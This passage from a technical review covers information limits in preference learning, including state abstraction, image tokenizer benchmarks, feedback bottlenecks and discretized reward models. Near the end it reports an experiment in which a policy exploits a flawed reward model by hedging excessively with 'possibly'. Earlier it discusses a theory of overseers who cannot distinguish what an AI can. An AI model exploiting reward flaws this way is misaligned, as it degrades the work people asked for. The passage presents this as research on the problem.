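Here H is the entropy of the merged states, roughly the number of bits needed to identify which one the agent is in, and the divergence measures how much the agent's choice of actions differs from the expert's. DIBS alternates between two steps. It assigns each state to a merged state that is common and whose policy resembles the expert's in that state, then recomputes each merged state's policy as the average of the expert's behaviour across its members. This reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best abstraction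 overall.

A bound connects the substitute to the original aim. If the average divergence is at most k, the average loss of value is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. With k = 0.02, the agent loses at most a fifth of that maximum, and when k is 0.5 or more, the bound gives no useful limit. Abel tested DIBS on Four Rooms, a small grid of connected rooms, with weights from 0 to 20. He also tested an approximate version on the Atari game Breakout. The experiments showed a trade-off between compression and performance, and the abstractions were smaller than the theory's bound on their size.

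Earlier experiments in the same dissertation more closely resemble the poster example. In one version of Four Rooms, the agent could repaint the whole grid in any of four colours, which had no effect on its reward but meant that each position corresponded to four states. Abstractions computed from the values of actions could merge these states, and agents that used them collected more reward and found good policies sooner. In a larger grid without colours, Abel merged each room into a single state, which discarded the agent's position within the room, and learning collapsed.

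Keeping enough information for a good policy does not guarantee that an agent will find that policy. Abel proves this with a chain of three states that has a large reward at the far end. The abstraction merges the first two states, but the agent could still reach the reward by always moving right. However, the learning algorithm, R-Max, first cycles through left, right and stay. Each step left undoes the previous step right, so the agent never reaches the third state, treats it as unreachable, and settles for a tiny reward near the start. The agent loses almost the whole reward in learning, even though the abstraction allows a policy that loses none. A code fitted tightly to a preference could fail in the same way, since a policy has to learn to use it.

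Value equivalence applies the same idea to an agent's model of its surroundings. Agents often plan by updating their estimate V of how good each state is:

new V(s) = E[R(s, a) + V(s′)]

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and the average runs over the policy's actions and the model's predictions. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this update comes out the same under both for every combination in the set. A driving simulator that puts the clouds in the wrong places is equivalent to an accurate one as long as no value function in the set depends on clouds.

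Arumugam and Van Roy turn this into a distortion measure, the largest squared difference between the two updates. They prove that the rate-distortion function never rises when the set shrinks, so an agent with fewer purposes never needs more bits. The choice of measure also affects how fast the agent is guaranteed to learn. Their bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states when the measure is based on updates, but with the square root of that number when it is based only on the values of the best actions. For 10,000 states, those factors are 10,000 and 100, leaving aside the other terms. Both are upper bounds, so actual agents may differ by less.

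### What image tokenizers lose

*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well real tokenizers preserve text and faces. It uses 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text, from street signs to receipts, and another 6,398 images containing 17,700 faces. The benchmark includes only text that a recognition model reads correctly in the original image, so misreadings after encoding and decoding probably come from the tokenizer. A word counts as correct only if every character matches, including capitals. For faces, a recognition network turns the original and the reconstruction into lists of numbers, and the score is their cosine similarity, with 1 for a perfect match.

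The table gives results for 256×256-pixel images, with text accuracy in per cent. The label 16× means the tokenizer shrinks the image sixteenfold in each direction before coding it. The top row shows the loss from resizing alone.

| Tokenizer | Kind | Small text | Medium text | Large text | Small faces | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | – | 86.1 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
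| LlamaGen, 16× | Discrete | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.3 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| LlamaGen, 8× | Discrete | 4.4 | 17.9 | 66.0 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| UniTok, 16× | Discrete | 13.5 | 42.9 | 77.4 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| VA-VAE, 16× | Continuous | 6.9 | 28.3 | 76.0 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 8× | Continuous | 50.7 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The size of a code clearly matters. The two LlamaGen tokenizers share a design, but the 8× version uses four times as many tokens per image, and its accuracy on large text is 66 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the other. FLUX scores best, and its continuous representation is far larger than any of the discrete codes.

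Size does not explain all the results in the table, though. UniTok, a discrete tokenizer that uses several codebooks at once, preserves text better than the continuous VA-VAE but preserves faces worse, so no single scale of quality could rank the two. The usual measures of reconstruction also don't reflect UniTok's advantage on text. On the text images, VA-VAE scores higher on all four measures that Wu and colleagues report, even though its text is less readable. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy, is 21.9, compared with 20.6 for UniTok.

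*VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question using 100 posters for invented films, 100 pages of research abstracts, the same abstracts in four other languages, and 100 pictures full of fine texture. The multimodal model Gemma 3 read the text before and after reconstruction. Continuous tokenizers did best overall, but their lead depended heavily on the content. On English abstracts, the discrete tokenizer Infinity-d64 and the continuous tokenizer FLUX each got about 0.2 per cent of characters wrong. On the texture pictures, Infinity-d64's error on a perceptual measure was 17 times that of FLUX.

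The benchmark also includes a case where a larger code did worse on posters. MaskBiT has versions with 16 and 18 bits per token. The 18-bit version reconstructed ordinary photographs and textures slightly better, but its character error rate on posters was 79 per cent, against 73 per cent for the 16-bit version. Lin and colleagues conclude that preserving text depends on more than nominal capacity. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because neither version left the posters readable and the 18-bit version had the lower character error rate on abstracts.

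Training a tokenizer on more images of text does little to change what it keeps. Wu and colleagues trained tokenizers with and without an extra 230,000 text-rich images. The extra images raised mean accuracy from 3.0 to 3.9 per cent at 16× and from 26.0 to 27.5 per cent at 8×. They infer that architecture matters more than data. Their experiment did not test whether the type of loss matters, because every version trained on the same kind.

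### Changing the loss and keeping the size

Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InsightTok*, changed the loss. Their tokenizer has the usual reconstruction, perceptual and adversarial terms, plus two more for text and faces. Detectors first mark the regions of each training image that contain either. During training, a text-recognition network processes each marked piece of text in the original and in the reconstruction, and the new term penalises differences between its internal features in the two cases:

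L_text = Σ (area of region ÷ area of image) × (average squared difference in features)

The face term works the same way, after software rotates and scales each face to a standard position. Weighting by area prevents tiny, nearly hopeless pieces of text from dominating the loss.

For 512-by-512-pixel images, the resulting tokenizer's codes are the same size as LlamaGen's. Yue and colleagues compared this tokenizer with earlier ones on the TokBench images.

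| Tokenizer | Codebook entries | Bits per pixel | Mean text accuracy (%) | Mean face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 16,384 | 0.055 | 15.01 | 0.25 |
| O-MAGVIT2 | 16,384 | 0.055 | 20.62 | 0.26 |
| IBQ | 16,384 | 0.055 | 24.16 | 0.27 |
| O-MAGVIT2 | 262,144 | 0.070 | 27.33 | 0.31 |
| Emu3.5-IBQ | 131,072 | 0.066 | 41.52 | 0.30 |
| VAR | 4,096 | 0.103 | 29.31 | 0.32 |
| InsightTok | 16,384 | 0.055 | 53.05 | 0.36 |

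InsightTok more than doubles the text accuracy of IBQ, the best earlier tokenizer of its size, while O-MAGVIT2 gains under seven points from a codebook sixteen times larger. The O-MAGVIT2 result makes the case look slightly stronger than it is, because the larger codebook adds only four bits to each 14-bit token. Using more tokens is a stronger test of size. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the 8× LlamaGen tokenizer reaches 52.56 per cent text accuracy at this resolution. InsightTok's new loss therefore produced about as much readable text as a fourfold increase in the number of tokens.

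InsightTok is a large network, with 426 million parameters, so some of its lead over the others could come from its size. Researchers tested this with an ablation, removing the text and face terms from the loss. Without them, the same network scores 30.89 per cent on text and 0.29 on faces. About 22 of the 29 points by which InsightTok beats IBQ on text therefore come from the new terms, and about seven from everything else. With a codebook of 65,536 entries, the text score is 35.46 per cent without the terms and 55.69 per cent with them. At either codebook size, adding the terms raises the text score far more than quadrupling the codebook does.

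The training images aren't the explanation either. In a series of runs with a smaller network, Yue and colleagues changed only the share of detected text and face regions that counted in the new loss terms. Text accuracy was 30.08 per cent when a tenth of the regions counted and 40.64 per cent when all of them did.

When the researchers froze the encoder and codebook and trained only the decoder with the new terms, accuracy on text rose only from 23.52 to 24.15 per cent. Training everything raised it to 40.64 per cent. The codes themselves had to change, presumably because the old ones no longer contained the shapes of the letters in any form the decoder could use.

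If the number of bits is fixed, preserving text better should make something else worse. Without the area weighting, text accuracy reached 55.18 per cent, but PSNR on general photographs fell from 23.65 to 22.41. With the weighting, PSNR was almost unchanged at 23.64, and a second measure of general quality got slightly worse. Either the old code was wasting capacity, or the new one loses details that these measures don't pick up. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference would matter to anyone who cares about such details.

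These experiments did not measure which reconstructions people preferred. Readable text is a safe stand-in for preference for most purposes, and the network that scores it is different from the one in the loss. The face score is less independent because the recognition models in the loss and the test both come from the ArcFace line of work. Some of the gain on faces may reflect features that these networks respond to but people do not.

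The improvement carries over to generated images. Yue and colleagues trained two image generators with seven billion parameters in the same way, one on InsightTok's codes and one on LlamaGen's. On a test of rendering quotations of 100 to 300 characters on a blank background, the InsightTok generator scored 95.83 out of 100 for matching the text, and the LlamaGen generator scored 79.86. A measure of face quality in crowd scenes was 23.33 with InsightTok and 22.29 with LlamaGen, and scores for following general prompts were nearly the same. But Janus-Pro, an earlier generator with a very similar design and the LlamaGen tokenizer, scored only 32.29 on the quotations. It works at a lower resolution and had different training data, while the two new generators had been trained on artificial images of text. Those differences had a larger effect than the tokenizer, which suggests that much of Janus-Pro's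 trouble with text was a learning limit.

Size still matters when a code makes a better choice of what to keep. InsightTok gets small text right only 16 per cent of the time. It uses about one thirty-seventh as many nominal bits as SDXL's continuous tokenizer and comes close to it on text, at 53 per cent against 57, but is far behind on faces, scoring 0.36 against 0.55. FLUX uses about 146 times as many bits as InsightTok and reaches 88 per cent on text and 0.86 on faces.

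### Codebook entries that go unused

Unused entries can also make the size of a codebook misleading. Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* that VQGAN, an influential early tokenizer, used 5.9 per cent of its 16,384 entries. That is about 970 entries, so each token could carry at most 9.9 bits instead of 14. A version of LlamaGen's tokenizer with longer codebook vectors used 0.29 per cent, or about 48 entries, which limits each token to fewer than six bits.

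The nearest-vector step causes this. Only the entries nearest to the encoder's outputs receive a gradient, and the others stay where they are. As the encoder changes during training, its outputs move away from these unused entries, which makes them even less likely to be selected. Training also pulls each selected entry towards the encoder's previous output, not its current one, so even the entries in use lag a step behind.

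Several methods keep more of a codebook's entries in use. One is to shorten the vectors. LlamaGen's tokenizer uses 97 per cent of its entries when each has eight numbers instead of 256. InsightTok restarts idle entries. It keeps a running count of how often the encoder selects each one, and moves any below a threshold to the position of a randomly chosen encoder output. Zhu and colleagues pass the whole codebook through a shared linear layer, so that a gradient for one entry shifts all of them. Chang and colleagues found that this breaks down as the learning rate falls or the codebook grows. They replaced the layer with a small transformer that compresses groups of entries, mixes information across the groups, and expands them back to full size. All 262,144 entries of their largest codebook stayed in use, and they could discard the transformer after training.

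When a codebook uses all its entries, its effective size equals its nominal size, but reconstruction quality can still vary. Chang and colleagues measured reconstructions with rFID, which compares the overall statistics of the original and decoded images and is lower for better matches. With 16,384 entries in full use, their tokenizer scored 2.61 when the learning rate stayed constant and 1.30 when it fell during training. LlamaGen's tokenizer, with 97 per cent use, scored 2.19. Increasing Chang and colleagues' codebook to 262,144 fully used entries improved the score from 1.30 to 0.95, a smaller gain than the change in learning rate produced. InsightTok's codebook was close to full use early in training, before the text and face terms took effect, so its gain on text doesn't come from bringing idle entries into use.

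### Preferences that nobody has stated yet

A developer can add a loss for text only after deciding that text matters, and the people who later give feedback may care about something that no loss protected. Value equivalence theory makes this objection precise. Grimm and colleagues, cited by Arumugam and Van Roy, showed that if models are compared on every possible policy and value function, only the true model is equivalent to the environment, so a representation that must serve every preference can't leave anything out. DIBS has the same problem because it needs an expert whose behaviour already shows which differences matter.

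The InsightTok experiments show that a targeted loss can improve text without improving faces, or faces without improving text, even though both consist of fine lines in small areas. In the smaller network, the text term alone raised text accuracy from 23.52 to 41.36 per cent and left face similarity at 0.27. The face term alone raised face similarity to 0.37 and left text accuracy at 23.47 per cent. The researchers also worked only with English text. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a tokenizer called BSQ-ViT got 5 per cent of characters wrong in English abstracts, 59 per cent in Korean and 79 per cent in Chinese. Its images were only 256 pixels wide, which makes dense characters hard to preserve with any tokenizer, but a developer who had tested it only in English would not have seen the higher error rates.

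The objection is weaker when people's preferences are predictable. Yue and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which faces and text drew people's gaze whatever their task, so a developer can be fairly confident that these will matter before collecting any feedback. When the terms protecting text and faces were used together, text accuracy was 40.64 per cent and face similarity 0.35, only slightly below what each term achieved alone. However, nobody has shown how many such terms a code of this size could accommodate before they began to compete.

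How much a code's size matters depends on how well a developer can guess which attributes new preferences will concern. Suppose images have 100 independent yes-or-no attributes and a code has room for 20, at one bit each. If the next preference is equally likely to concern any of the 100, the code will have kept the right attribute one time in five, and only more bits can improve those odds. But if 80 per cent of new preferences concern the same 20 attributes, a developer who knows which 20 can serve those preferences with 20 bits, while one who doesn't would need 80 bits to do as well.

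## The case that human feedback is the tighter limit

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, and a dataset of 100,000 comparisons carries at most 100,000 bits. LlamaGen's tokenizer encodes each image in 14,336 bits, so the whole dataset carries at most about as much information as seven encoded images. By this measure, the detail in human judgements is a much tighter limit than the detail in representations.

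If raters comparing two outputs pick the wrong one 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and less if it was predictable. Developers often pair outputs at random, which produces many predictable answers. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared random pairing with other methods. When the number of comparisons was limited, the best method was a Swiss tournament, of the kind used in chess, that chose pairs by how much information they were likely to yield.

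But the count doesn't refute a representation limit, because the two totals measure different things. The bits in an image's code select one image from all those the decoder can make, while the bits in a dataset select one preference from all those people might have. Suppose a listener's ideal voice speed is one of 256 evenly spaced speeds. If the listener chooses between two speeds equally far from the middle of the remaining range, the answer shows which half contains the ideal, so eight such answers can find it. If the decoder can produce only four speeds, the last six answers don't help it choose a speed. Eight bits of feedback are then more than the representation can use, even if its codes for the rest of the recording contain thousands of bits.

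The number of ratings matters more when preferences differ from person to person. Someone who rates 20 pairs gives at most 20 bits of information about their taste, enough to answer 20 yes-or-no questions if every rating is reliable and every pair is well chosen. Even if the tokenizer preserves hundreds of attributes, the model could not learn that person's preferences about the rest from those ratings.

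### Values, judgements and signals

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a lower bound on error from the scarcity of feedback. In its model, a person's values lead to a judgement, which leads to a signal such as a click or a rating. Each stage can lose information. The capacity C is the smaller of the two stages' capacities, averaged over contexts, and by the data-processing inequality the signal can't carry more than C bits about the values.

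Suppose a person wants one of M equally likely things, and each has its own right response. The right response has a loss of at most ε, and any response that suits a different target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can identify one of M possibilities from incomplete information, then gives

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

where risk is the average loss. If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero. Take ε = 0 and Δ = 1, so that the risk is at least the chance of a wrong response. With 1,024 possible targets and a capacity of 4 bits, logarithms to base 2 give

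risk ≥ 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5

With four bits of feedback and 1,024 possible targets, the learner must fail at least half the time. The actual failure rate depends on the form the feedback takes. Four error-free yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible combinations, so the learner can be right about at most 16 of the targets and fails 98 per cent of the time. Feedback that reveals the target in 40 per cent of cases, and nothing otherwise, also averages 4 bits, but the learner then fails only about 60 per cent of the time. For a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound requires a capacity of at least 8 bits.

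The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot lower the risk below the bound. This is because the learner in the model receives only one signal about each target, and every additional label comes with a newly drawn target. If raters give n independent labels about the same target, those labels can carry a total of up to nC bits. In the example, the bound becomes max(0, 1 − (4n + 1)/10), which is 0.5 for one label, 0.1 for two and zero for three.

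Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a bound of this kind for repeated labels. The learner has to identify which of M reward functions produced them:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + log 2) / log M

Each d limits how well one label can distinguish any two of the candidate functions. Every informative label adds to the sum, so enough of them bring the bound to zero. Cao's claim that more labels can't help therefore fails for repeated, independent labels about one target. However, if a label is equally likely under every candidate, its d can be zero, and repeating it doesn't help.

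The argument that human feedback is the tighter limit holds when each label concerns a different target, as when many users each make a one-off request and give a single rating, or when several labels reflect the same incomplete judgement. If a rater overlooks a misspelt word in a poster and then answers ten questions about it from memory, the extra answers may correct a mistaken click, but they can't reveal the misspelling. More raters help only if some of them notice it. But most preference training is meant to teach rules that many people share, such as that lettering should be legible, and for those rules the evidence from different labels adds up.

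### When the model distinguishes more than its overseer

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, considers two agents that observe the same events but have different amounts of memory. Each agent's memory determines which histories, or sequences of observations, it can tell apart. Histories that an agent cannot distinguish form a group. The larger agent, A, has |Q_A| groups, and the smaller one, B, has |Q_B|, each of which contains one or more of A's. If B's groups all contain the same number of A's and every group is equally common, A can identify the right one by sending

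R_crit = log|Q_A| − log|Q_B|

bits at each step. In one simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states distinguished 781 groups and an agent with a single state distinguished 289, so this critical rate was log₂(781/289), or 1.43 bits.

Nixon proves that some loss is unavoidable below this rate when the groups are equally common. With R bits, A can send only 2^R messages. If one of B's groups contains more than 2^R of A's groups, at least two of them must share a message, and B will sometimes confuse them. The theorem's lower bound on the resulting loss is c, the smallest difference in A's beliefs, actions and expected value between histories that B confuses. The proof supports only a lower bound of c times the probability of a confusion, which may be small.

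The critical rate is also a poor guide when some groups are much more common than others. In the same environment, the average information B lacked was 0.29 bits per step when the agents acted at random and 0.08 bits, about one-nineteenth of the critical rate, when they acted nearly optimally. Encoding many steps together can approach these averages because it uses few bits for common cases.

To apply this to human oversight, Nixon treats an AI system as A and a person as B. Under the conditions above, the lower bound on the rate is then a theorem about messages from the AI to the person. Nixon also constructs a scheme that achieves a given accuracy, under further assumptions about memoryless behaviour. Nixon describes the conclusions about RLHF, debate and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) as qualitative, and they are not theorems. In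 RLHF, the person sends comparisons to the AI, which is the opposite direction from the theorem. Nixon predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the critical rate, but nobody can calculate that number from the prediction because the number of groups is unknown for both people and large language models.

The critical rate counts every distinction the person lacks, including those that make no difference to anyone. Nixon acknowledges that the rate for the distinctions that matter could be substantially lower.

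### Rankings without strengths

Another weakness of comparisons is that they show which response is better but not by how much, and collecting more of them cannot fix this. The table adapts an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025). A model can answer three requests with strategy A, B or C, and the numbers give the value of each answer. The value of C differs between two possible cases.

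| Strategy | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, first case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, second case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model cannot distinguish the requests, so it has to use one strategy for all three. C is best in the first case and A in the second. Yet the rankings are the same in both: A, C, B for the first two requests and B, C, A for the third. An algorithm that receives only rankings can't distinguish the cases, even if it receives infinitely many and none contain errors. Standard RLHF in effect gives a strategy two points for each first place and one for each second place. A gets four points, C three and B two, so RLHF selects A in both cases.

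Zhao and colleagues prove that such failures can be severe. They describe a pretrained model as a set S of strategies and an internal representation that determines which strategy handles each request. For any such model and any training algorithm, some set of values exists for which error-free rankings lead to a result worse than the best available one by a factor of order √|S|. With 100 strategies, the factor is around ten, up to a constant. The proof sorts requests into groups that are similar to each other in every representation the model could learn, and gives each group a different favourite strategy. It then chooses, from the values consistent with the rankings, those that make the algorithm's choice worst. The theorem covers only this worst case and doesn't show how often ordinary preferences resemble it.

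The result also depends on a coarse representation, because it assumes that there are far more possible requests than internal representations. In the table's example, a model that could distinguish the requests would earn 3 by using A for the first two and B for the third, and it could learn this from rankings alone. In the first case, a model that cannot distinguish them could earn 2.7 by learning from numerical scores, but it earns 2 from rankings. The representation limit is therefore 0.3 and the learning limit 0.7. Feedback causes the larger loss here, but only because the representation has merged the requests.

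Inconsistent answers can supply some of the missing information, because under the Bradley–Terry model wider agreement indicates a larger gap in value. Using them this way requires knowing how disagreement relates to strength of preference. Zhao and colleagues show that if the chance of winning is proportional to a response's value, rather than to its exponential, the worst-case factor is of order |S|. This factor is larger than before because the theorem also allows some requests to be worth more than others.

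Asking raters directly how strong their preferences are works better. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor if raters also give numerical scores, and the number of scores needed grows only as log²|S|. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons alone cannot reliably identify the model that people would prefer overall, because they do not show whether fixing a factual error in one answer is worth more than improving the style of another. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses. Models trained with these judgements did better on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, than models trained on comparisons alone.

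### Differences that raters cannot perceive

Raters also have limited powers of discrimination. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, argued that people can't perfectly discriminate between levels of utility, contrary to the usual theory. In his model, a person with utility function u prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is the just-noticeable difference. This kind of ordering is a semiorder. Suppose someone likes a voice better the faster it is, utility equals speed, and δ is 0.05. They notice no difference between speeds of 0.50 and 0.54, or between 0.54 and 0.58, but they prefer 0.58 to 0.50. Indifference in each of the smaller steps doesn't imply indifference over the whole distance.

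Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the starting level. If the smallest change in speed that listeners notice is 5 per cent, there are only about 14 noticeable steps between 100 and 200 words a minute. A four-bit code with 16 well-placed speeds would match what listeners can tell apart, and a larger codebook would add distinctions they couldn't hear even when comparing two speeds directly.

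Comparisons can teach a learner about differences smaller than δ. In the example above, the listener prefers 0.58 to 0.50 and notices no difference between 0.58 and 0.54. A learner can infer from these two answers that 0.54 is better than 0.50, although the listener can't hear the difference. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* shows how to build Luce's threshold into a preference model, so that "no noticeable difference" counts as an answer.

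With enough such reference points, a learner can infer a good deal about utility from thresholds. *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* notes that utility functions are almost unique when just-noticeable differences are positive. If a person could detect every difference, their rankings would fit any set of values in the same order. A threshold therefore gives the learner a unit for measuring preference strength, which the rankings in Zhao and colleagues' example lacked.

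Real thresholds aren't this sharp. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) describes a model with two thresholds. People never report differences below the lower one, always report those above the upper one, and may or may not report those in between. Inferences from a reference point then become less reliable, and a learner may need many repeated answers. A learner can't use comparisons to learn about a difference that never affects an answer, however many reference points raters hear. For example, listeners lose nothing if a model can't learn to remove an ultrasonic tone from a recording, unless they have another reason to care, such as a dog that can hear it.

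Unnoticed differences can also add up. Suppose developers ask raters to compare each new version of a voice only with the previous one, and each version is slower by 0.04. After ten versions the speed has fallen by 0.4, although no rater has reported a change. Raters would notice the change if they compared the tenth version with the original.

Human perception is not the tighter limit for some of the details that image tokenizers lose. LlamaGen's 16× tokenizer, for example, left almost none of the small text in TokBench's images readable. People immediately notice smudged text, and a few comparisons are enough to show that they dislike it.

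### Differences that raters overlook

A rater may also miss a difference that they could perceive and would care about, such as a wrong date in a fluent answer. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two responses are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over the other are

η + β · Δ

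Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after full consideration, β measures attention, and η covers habits such as favouring the first option. When η = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If β then falls to 0.1, the rater's chance of choosing the better response when Δ = 3 drops from 95 to 57 per cent. A reward model that assumes equal attention would treat the two responses as nearly equal in value.

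More labels can compensate for weak attention, but at a steep price. To tell which of two responses is better with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, a learner needs at least

n = 3.24 / (β²Δ²)

labels, assuming it knows β and the size of the gap. For a gap of 3 points, that is 36 labels when β is 0.1 and 3,600 when β is 0.01. If β is zero, no number is enough.

Uneven attention causes errors that more labels of the same kind do not fix. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time, because the difference between B and C is easier to see. The majority is right about every pair, but one set of Bradley–Terry scores can't match all three percentages, and the best fit ranks B above A. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and habit,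 since many combinations of the three predict the same answers.

Xing looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Of the 57,477 votes, 31 per cent were ties, which may mean that voters saw no difference or that they thought the answers equally good or bad. In the remaining votes, 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds formed cycles that no single set of scores could reproduce, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where only chance produced cycles (p = 0.008). After correction for chance, ignoring the cycles lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. Pooling different voters and prompts could also have produced the cycles. But the small effect doesn't show that voters rarely miss important differences, because attention that is equally weak for every pair creates no cycles.

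Xing suggests studying whether more time, better information or help from AI would make raters' comparisons more informative. For differences that raters miss, these changes could help more than additional labels or a larger codebook. If raters never read the dose printed on a medicine packet, their comparisons contain no information about whether it is right, even when the tokenizer preserves every digit. Whether the code can express the dose matters only once someone points it out to the raters and they can supply that information.

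## The case that coarse representations help preference learning

Suppose four recordings are equally good, but a reward model scores them 7.00, 7.01, 7.02 and 7.03. Because GRPO rescales each group's scores to the same spread, it treats these the same as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The update then pushes the policy towards whatever raised the last recording's score by a few hundredths of a point. If the reward model rounded its scores to whole numbers, all four would tie and the update would favour none.

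Merging small differences can therefore stop a policy from learning things that nobody asked for. It may also make the policy's choices easier to learn, because a finer code gives the policy more possibilities to predict. Researchers have tested the first idea on reward models trained on human preferences. The evidence for the second comes mostly from image generators and robots that learned without preference data.

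### Oversensitive rewards

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses. One of the paper's prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019, so any of that year's champions is correct. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Juan Sebastián Cabal −15.4 and Robert Farah −19.3, although Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles together. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, a higher score than Farah's.

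Most benchmarks for reward models miss this problem because they compare a good response with a bad one. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two properties. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

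Their argument that the two properties conflict starts from a simple model of a reward:

r = s·u + d + η

Here u is the response's true utility, which takes whole-number values, s is the distance between one level of utility and the next, and d is a constant. The last term, η, is a spurious preference, such as a liking for a certain tone, and is equally likely to be anywhere between −s/2 and s/2. Two values of η always differ by less than s, so a better response always scores higher, and with zero tolerance the model discriminates perfectly. But two equally good responses almost never have exactly the same η, so its specificity is zero. With ε measured in units of s, a larger tolerance gives

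discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

where the first formula is for responses one level apart. The average of the two is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78 per cent and specificity 89 per cent. If there are only two levels of utility, a single threshold halfway between them does better, raising both to 100 per cent.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that utility comes in levels. If people valued every small improvement, no two responses would be equally good, and merging scores could only lose information. Viswanathan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. Luce's just-noticeable differences support that premise, but they don't produce separate levels, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

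### Grouping the scores

Since nobody knows the true levels, the researchers estimate them with reward clustering. This method scores each response four times, each time switching off about 2 per cent of the network's units at random, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the scores. From this it calculates the probability that two responses' rewards differ by at most Δ. It then forms groups in which every pair exceeds a required probability, and replaces the original scores with the groups' ranks. Reward clustering made GRPO training about 15 per cent slower.

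For the Skywork models, Δ was 10 and the required probability was 0.8. Suppose three responses score 0, 4 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 3. Responses four points apart have a 92 per cent chance of lying within Δ, and responses eight points apart have a 68 per cent chance. The first and last must therefore be in different groups. The middle one can join either, so the method separates it from one of two equally close responses. Ranks also discard the distances between groups, so rewards of 0, 20 and 100 become 1, 2 and 3. This loses more information about the strength of preferences, which comparisons already record poorly.

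The table shows results on a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark whose prompts can have several correct answers. The tolerance is a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, as percentages. The median split is a cruder method that gives one score to responses above the median and another to the rest.

| Reward model | Original scores | Median split | Clustering |
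|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for all four models, whereas the median split lowered it. But a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one, fell from 83 to 35 per cent for GRM. Whether the gain in the average outweighs this drop depends on how much harm each kind of error does in training, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

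### Training on discretized rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues examined that harm by building a dataset with a known flaw. In 80 per cent of its comparisons, the preferred response followed the instructions correctly and the other did not. In the remaining 20 per cent, both responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words like "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a reward model on this dataset. A policy trained on the reward model's original scores improved at first, then got worse at following instructions as it hedged more. By the end, it answered a riddle with sentence fragments full of "possibly". A policy trained on discretized rewards hedged less and remained good at following instructions.

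The researchers in this experiment had decided in advance that hedging was undesirable. Clustering suppressed hedging because it had only a small effect on the scores, and would have suppressed a real but weak preference for cautious language in the same way.

They also ran a more realistic test, using GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on 60,000 prompts. They compared original and discretized rewards across four reward models, two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and three benchmarks, making 24 comparisons. In ten of these, discretized rewards did better by more than one standard deviation, and the other 14 showed no clear difference.

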